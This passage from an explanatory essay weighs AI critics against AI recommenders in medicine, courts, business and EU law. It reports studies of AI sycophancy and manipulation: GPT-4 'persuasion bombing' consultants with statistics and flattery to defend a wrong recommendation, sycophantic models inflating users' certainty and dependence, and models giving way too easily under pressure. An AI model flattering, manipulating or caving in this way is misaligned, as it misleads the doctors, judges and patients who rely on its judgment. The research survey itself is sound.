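People can also act as the critic and test the AI's answer themselves. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school, describes a study in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, the model defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of openness, but kept its original conclusion even when that was wrong. The article gives no figure for how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of how the model behaved than of how it affected the consultants' judgment.

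Newer models can have the opposite fault of giving way too easily. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeatedly pressed GPT-5.4-mini to accept incorrect or alternative answers to factual questions. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% when they had instructed it to put accuracy above agreement. A model that always gives way is as unhelpful to someone checking an answer as one that never does, because neither model's response depends on whether the challenge was good.

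This is a problem for letting the AI diagnose and the doctor criticise. A doctor in Everett and colleagues' trial got a correction after telling the model that the patient had no fever, but that doctor could point to a recorded temperature. When a dispute is about how to weigh the evidence, arguing with the model may only produce more arguments. Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI criticise the first one's output. Buijsman and colleagues advise against making people correct an AI at all, because its failures are rare and hard to detect and people's attention wanders. They prefer to give the person and the AI independent or complementary tasks.

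### Why people may prefer flattery

When an AI simply agrees with people, which researchers call sycophancy, it can reduce their competence, because they lose the signals that would have told them to think again. This can happen even though they keep the final say, feel in control, and have no foreign values imposed on them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

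Political discussions show a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which agreeable chatbots made participants more certain of their views and disagreeable ones made them less certain. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts caused the effect on certainty, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. This suggests that a critic could be friendly about a doctor's effort and still be frank about the evidence.

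Some studies have found no evidence that an AI's agreement strengthens people's beliefs. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that an AI told to strengthen those views did so. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with an AI for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those with a challenging one, but no more certain than those with a neutral one. Lower confidence helps people who are wrong, but it may also make a doctor doubt a correct diagnosis.

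The evidence on what people prefer is more consistent, though it has limits. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first AI as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't like the openly sycophantic versions any more than the ordinary model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed extra flattery less. People may be so used to fairly agreeable chatbots that they gain little from extra agreeableness, even though they notice when it is reduced.

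If a hospital let each doctor choose between an AI critic and an agreeable assistant, most might choose the assistant, including those who most needed the critic. But an AI critic may have an advantage over a human opponent. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they believed it came from an AI.

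### What AI companies ask of their models

Developers try to shape the default behaviour of general-purpose models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the section "Seek the truth together" in the 2025 version, models should avoid sycophancy and push back politely while respecting the user's final decision. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explicitly mentions epistemic autonomy. Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It may influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument.

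Both documents leave room for adversarial designs. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines in OpenAI's Model Spec, so a hospital could instruct a model to object to every diagnosis. Anthropic's constitution doesn't count arguing a side as lying if the user has asked for it. This exception fits the case of a doctor who knows that the software always objects, but fits much less well if the hospital has turned the objections on without telling the doctor.

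A company's models may also fail to follow such rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini after writing its rule against sycophancy. Yet GPT-5.1 helped people solve the number puzzle no more than an AI told to confirm their guesses did, and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first lowered that rate to 54.8%, so a hospital can improve on the default but should run its own tests of the result.

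### The patient's own judgment

A design can protect the doctor's epistemic autonomy while neglecting the patient's, which informed consent exists to protect. Informed consent requires patients to know enough about a treatment and its alternatives to choose for themselves.

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed that patients should be able to contest an AI's diagnosis. They argue that patients need information to do this, including what data the system uses, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. They have also proposed a right to a second opinion on diagnoses and treatment plans that involve AI, and suggest that another independent AI system might be able to provide it instead of a doctor.

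Independence is the difficult condition to meet, because two systems trained on similar data may share mistakes. A system that sees the first diagnosis may also repeat it, as often happened in Everett and colleagues' trial. A second doctor who has read the first one's notes may do the same, but can also examine the patient and ask new questions.

A doctor should pass on an AI's objection if it could change the patient's decision. If last year's film confirms that the software mistook an old scar for a tumour, the patient gains little from hearing about it. If the doctor has checked and still can't rule out a tumour, the patient should know, because a further scan is now a reasonable option. The patient should also hear any objection that depends on values. For example, if a doctor recommends an operation and the AI objects that it could end the patient's career as a violinist, only the patient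 can say how much that matters.

Requiring doctors to tell patients about every objection the AI raises would work badly if the AI plays devil's advocate, because patients would hear a persuasive case against every diagnosis without learning which ones were doubtful. If the AI objects selectively, the doctor should briefly explain each objection and what checking it revealed. The AI's full argument could overwhelm a patient who has no way to test its claims.

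Many patients can already get a second opinion from a chatbot at home. Someone who dreads surgery may ask whether it is reasonable to wait, and may get a yes from a sycophantic model because they seem to want one. Patients would get a more independent opinion by giving the chatbot their symptoms and test results without mentioning the doctor's diagnosis or their own hopes. A clinic could do this for them with a second system, and a doctor could then discuss with the patient any differences between the two opinions.

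## Which design for which stakes and domain

The interests of patients, workers and employers can conflict, so the best design may depend on the decision. The most direct advice comes from two papers that share three authors but differ on medical diagnosis. Malone and colleagues suggest ordinary collaboration, while Afroogh and colleagues suggest adversarial AI.

### Two sets of advice

Malone and colleagues weigh harm to the worker against the harm that mistakes do to everyone else. They think a correct answer and an informed patient matter most when a doctor has to decide whether a tumour is cancerous, so ordinary collaboration may be better there. Their low-stakes example is a radio DJ choosing music that will get listeners dancing. An AI might choose better every time, but leaving the choice to the DJ is worth a slightly worse playlist.

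They also favour adversarial design for people who have information the AI lacks, such as a nurse who knows whether a patient will follow a treatment plan. They consider adversarial design more important for low-status workers, and for decisions that mainly affect the workers themselves, such as shift assignments.

These conditions can conflict. A nurse who decides which patients need urgent care makes high-stakes decisions, which favours ordinary collaboration. But the nurse also has less status than a surgeon and knows things about the patients that the AI doesn't, which favours adversarial design. Malone and colleagues don't explain how to weigh the conditions against each other. They introduce adversarial design with the example of an X-ray that may show a tumour, but later use a tumour as an example of where it may be unsuitable.

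Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks by risk, meaning how bad the consequences of a mistake would be, and by complexity, meaning how much judgment the task takes. Their grid has three levels of each, which they simplify to four zones:

| Zone | AI's role | Example | Closest example in Malone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, simple | Decides alone | Standard time-off requests | Shift scheduling: adversarial |
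| Low risk, complex | Works as a partner | Brainstorming | The DJ's playlist: adversarial |
| High risk, simple | Works under close human supervision | Dispensing medicines | None |
| High risk, complex | Criticises a decision that a person leads | Medical diagnosis | The tumour: ordinary collaboration |

Tasks in the middle of the grid mostly get a collaborative AI. In infrastructure inspection, for example, the AI looks for patterns and people oversee it. People's preferences can override the grid. Parents, for instance, may want to read their children a bedtime story even if an AI could do it.

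The evidence for the grid is thin. The case for letting AI decide simple requests on its own rests largely on research into which tasks people feel comfortable delegating, which is weak evidence about accuracy. For the adversarial role, Afroogh and colleagues cite Malone and colleagues' paper but don't explain why their own advice on diagnosis differs from it. They also cite a report on adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity, which uses "adversarial" in an unrelated security sense.

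### Where the disagreement is real

The conflict comes partly from the word "adversarial", which Afroogh and colleagues use for second opinions and Malone and colleagues don't. Both groups could therefore recommend the same software, which would read the X-ray after the doctor does and give its own conclusion.

The papers also have different aims. Malone and colleagues want to protect workers, so they are more willing to give up adversarial design as mistakes become more serious, while Afroogh and colleagues want to catch errors, so they see more need for it in those cases.

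Whether the choice between a recommender and a critic should depend on the stakes remains in dispute, and the answer turns on which prevents more mistakes. Suppose that over 100 decisions, a recommender does a worker 5 points of harm and a critic does none. If the recommender also prevents one more mistake than the critic, the critic is better when a mistake does 1 point of harm, and the recommender is better when it does 100. This is the pattern Malone and colleagues describe. But if the critic prevents more mistakes, it is better at any stakes, because it also does the worker less harm.

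Malone and colleagues' advice on tumours therefore depends on ordinary collaboration being more accurate, while Afroogh and colleagues' advice depends on criticism being more accurate. There is little evidence for either claim. In the closest experiments, the collaborative design did better at sorting news with a very accurate AI, but the critic did better in the blood-bank pilot study. No clinical study has compared a critic with a recommender on the same patients.

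There is also a disagreement about simple, low-risk work that defining "adversarial" doesn't resolve. Afroogh and colleagues accept letting an AI make these decisions without the worker because mistakes are minor and easy to fix, but Malone and colleagues value workers' control over their working lives even when little else is at stake.

### Skill and error costs as better guides

Afroogh and colleagues themselves quote a result that counts against sorting decisions by task alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered far more than the type of task. The *F* statistics, which measure how strongly a factor separates the results, were 81.8 for relative skill and 7.8 for task type. Afroogh and colleagues mention that the AI's role should depend on its performance and on the specialist's expertise, but their grid includes neither.

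Task type and stakes are separate factors. In Ma and colleagues' news-sorting experiment, the stakes stayed constant, but the most accurate role for the AI still changed from recommender to analyser when the AI was weaker.

Dai and Singh's model of patient pathways shows why stakes alone can be a poor guide to choosing a design. If a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary treatment both did ten times as much harm, every design's expected harm would also be ten times as high, and the same design would still be best. The ranking can change only if one error becomes more harmful relative to the other.

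In their glaucoma simulation, the better design depended on this ratio. When specialists caught only 60% of cases and a miss was three times as costly as an unnecessary treatment, second opinions from a highly sensitive AI cost 23% to 46% less than using the AI as a gatekeeper. When the two errors were equally costly, the gatekeeper cost 23% to 45% less than second opinions. For specialists who missed few cases, using AI on every patient could make results worse.

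The 38% to 68% figure from the same simulation is a cost saving, though Afroogh and colleagues present it as a reduction in missed diagnoses. The model does predict fewer missed diagnoses for most patients, but the reduction varies widely. For example, an AI might have 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a specialist 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. By Dai and Singh's formulas, a second opinion then cuts the chance of a missed diagnosis by 87.5% for a patient with a 30% chance of glaucoma, but by only 12.5% for a patient with a 5% chance. For patients with less than about a 2% chance, a second opinion makes a missed diagnosis more likely.

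Afroogh and colleagues also confuse two meanings of "risk". For Dai and Singh, an intermediate-risk patient has a middling probability of disease, but Afroogh and colleagues apply Dai and Singh's finding to tasks where mistakes have moderate consequences. Diagnosing a patient with a 33% chance of cancer could be intermediate-risk in the first sense and high-risk in the second, so they would advise both avoiding AI and using an adversarial one. The advice to avoid AI also contradicts their claim that leaving it out entirely is never justified.

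The grid also omits what would happen without the AI. Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, so mistakes are serious, yet Dai and Singh describe software that already acts as a gatekeeper for eye specialists. Fewer than 15% of patients with diabetes get the recommended annual examination, so for many the alternative is no examination at all, which makes the software's role seem more reasonable than it would if a specialist could examine everyone. In a trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh, using such software to sort patients raised doctors' productivity by 40%.

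High stakes can justify a slow critic or an extra reader that would be wasteful elsewhere, provided that the extra check makes decisions more accurate. Suppose that a second doctor's review adds 5 points of burden per case and prevents one missed diagnosis in every 100 cases. If a missed diagnosis does 150 points of harm, the review prevents an average of 1.5 points of harm per case, which is too little to justify it. The review becomes worthwhile if a missed diagnosis does 1,500 points of harm, because it then prevents an average of 15 points per case.

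### Bail, sentencing and legal rulings

Courts are a good test of this advice because the stakes are high, and judges have high status and have information the software lacks. In the United States, judges use software that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

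A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that the tool has no record of. By Malone and colleagues' reasoning, this favours a critic over a recommender. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also respond to irrelevant cues and that fatigue can affect them, so some of what judges add is noise. Checking whether the judge or the tool was right is also hard, because nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have reoffended if released.

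The tools are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure them by AUC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends higher than one who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. A review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

Suppose a judge plans to release 1,000 defendants, of whom 100 would reoffend. An AI critic with an AUC of 0.7 objects to the riskiest releases, with its threshold set to catch half of the 100. If the risk scores of those who would reoffend and those who wouldn't follow normal curves of equal width, the critic would also object to releasing about 206 of the other 900, so only about one objection in five would be right.

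Warnings in the German breast-screening study were right even less often, in about 9% of cases. But a false warning in that study led to a second look and perhaps a recall, whereas a judge who accepts a false warning jails someone who would not have reoffended. Both settings have high stakes, so a rule based on stakes would lead to the same design for both, even though a critic that makes sense in breast screening could do great harm in court.

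A court could instead have the critic object only when a judge is about to detain someone the tool rates as low-risk. This would make sense if needless detention is the worse error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of a risk threshold as normative rather than empirical, and the choice of which decisions the critic may challenge is normative too. Lawmakers or courts should make that choice, not the company that sells the software.

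Legal rulings raise a different problem, because no later event reveals the right answer. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a language model almost the same materials that human judges had received in an earlier experiment on a war crimes case. Versions of the case varied in the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges had been more likely than law students to favour the sympathetic defendant, and less influenced by precedent. Like the students, the model followed the law more closely than the judges did. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up with GPT-5, used a different experiment with judges and found no invented facts or logical errors in the model's legal reasoning.

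Whether this makes the model a better judge depends on what judges are for, as *Judge AI* acknowledges. A recommender could improve rulings if judges should apply the law strictly, but make them worse if judges should temper the law with mercy. An analyser that lists the relevant precedents would be useful on either view. A critic could also prompt the judge to explain a departure from precedent, but one that treated every departure as a mistake would favour the strict view.

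### Business plans and staff rotas

A devil's advocate may be more useful for a business plan than for a diagnosis, although a business plan has no answer key either. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) describes a trial run in which a language model produced 15 objections to the plan of a business school that had received a billion dollars from a donor and wanted to focus on technology and entrepreneurship. Two of the objections were that a curriculum built around current trends could quickly become outdated and that a school that invested in its students' companies could face ethical problems. Skilled staff would traditionally need days to prepare such a critique.

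The example shows that objections are now easy to produce, but not that they lead to better plans. There are two reasons to think they might. Managers can often respond to an objection by changing part of the plan, such as by reviewing the curriculum every two years, whereas a doctor who gives in to a bad objection in a yes-or-no diagnosis ends up with the wrong answer. Managers also make such decisions rarely, so they can spend a day on objections that a radiologist would have to deal with in seconds. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* notes that earlier research on devil's advocates concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers, so its findings may have little bearing on decisions of this kind.

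Afroogh and colleagues would probably recommend a different design for the business school's plan. They classify marketing strategy as intermediate in risk and high in complexity, a combination for which the AI proposes options and people choose. Managers could easily combine the two designs by asking the AI for options first and for objections once they have a draft.

The two papers' advice differs most on staff rotas. Malone and colleagues object to algorithms that set shifts for maximum efficiency, because the gain to customers is often small and the loss of control matters to workers. Afroogh and colleagues would let an AI handle standard time-off requests on its own. These tasks overlap, but a single request is simpler than a whole rota, and most employees would probably welcome instant approval.

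A hospital ward could follow both sets of advice. The AI would approve leave whenever enough staff would remain on duty and pass other requests to a manager, so only a person could refuse leave. The nurses would draw up the rota themselves, and a selective critic would point out problems such as a night shift with nobody qualified to give a certain drug. The critic could be very reliable because it would check the rota against written rules rather than make predictions. The ward should rate the risk of each kind of mistake separately, because a mistake in the rota could be dangerous even though rotas sound like low-stakes work.

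### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

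- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, one of them can be the person operating the system. This resembles an independent design, but neither person has to make a judgment before seeing the AI's match, so both could make the same mistake by trusting it.

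Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left its wording unchanged but set later dates:

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| In a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| In a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
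| Already in use before these dates | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if it was already in use |

The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some regulated products, if the safety law for those products protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products.

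Article 14 requires neither a collaborative nor an adversarial design. It mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give information or recommendations, so recommenders are the most obvious concern, though one with an override button, clear instructions and a warning about over-reliance might satisfy the wording. A critic could too, but it would need a similar warning because people can come to treat a lack of objections as approval.

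Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the persuasion experiment with American voters, many people suspected that the AI was trying to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the rule doesn't adequately address two causes of automation bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The system's provider has to make awareness possible, but the bias arises in the hospital or court that uses the system. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and users be accountable.

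They also note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful, as when Kenyan clinical officers failed to act on sound alerts. A hospital concerned only with automation bias might choose a human-first design because it reduces over-reliance, even if its staff then missed more diagnoses by rejecting correct advice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. One option is to give staff a mix of correct and deliberately wrong AI outputs and record how often they accept each. A hospital could do this with old scans whose diagnoses are known, and use the same test to compare a recommender with a critic. This would be much harder for a court. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that for many decisions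 it is difficult or even impossible to say what the unbiased outcome would have been.
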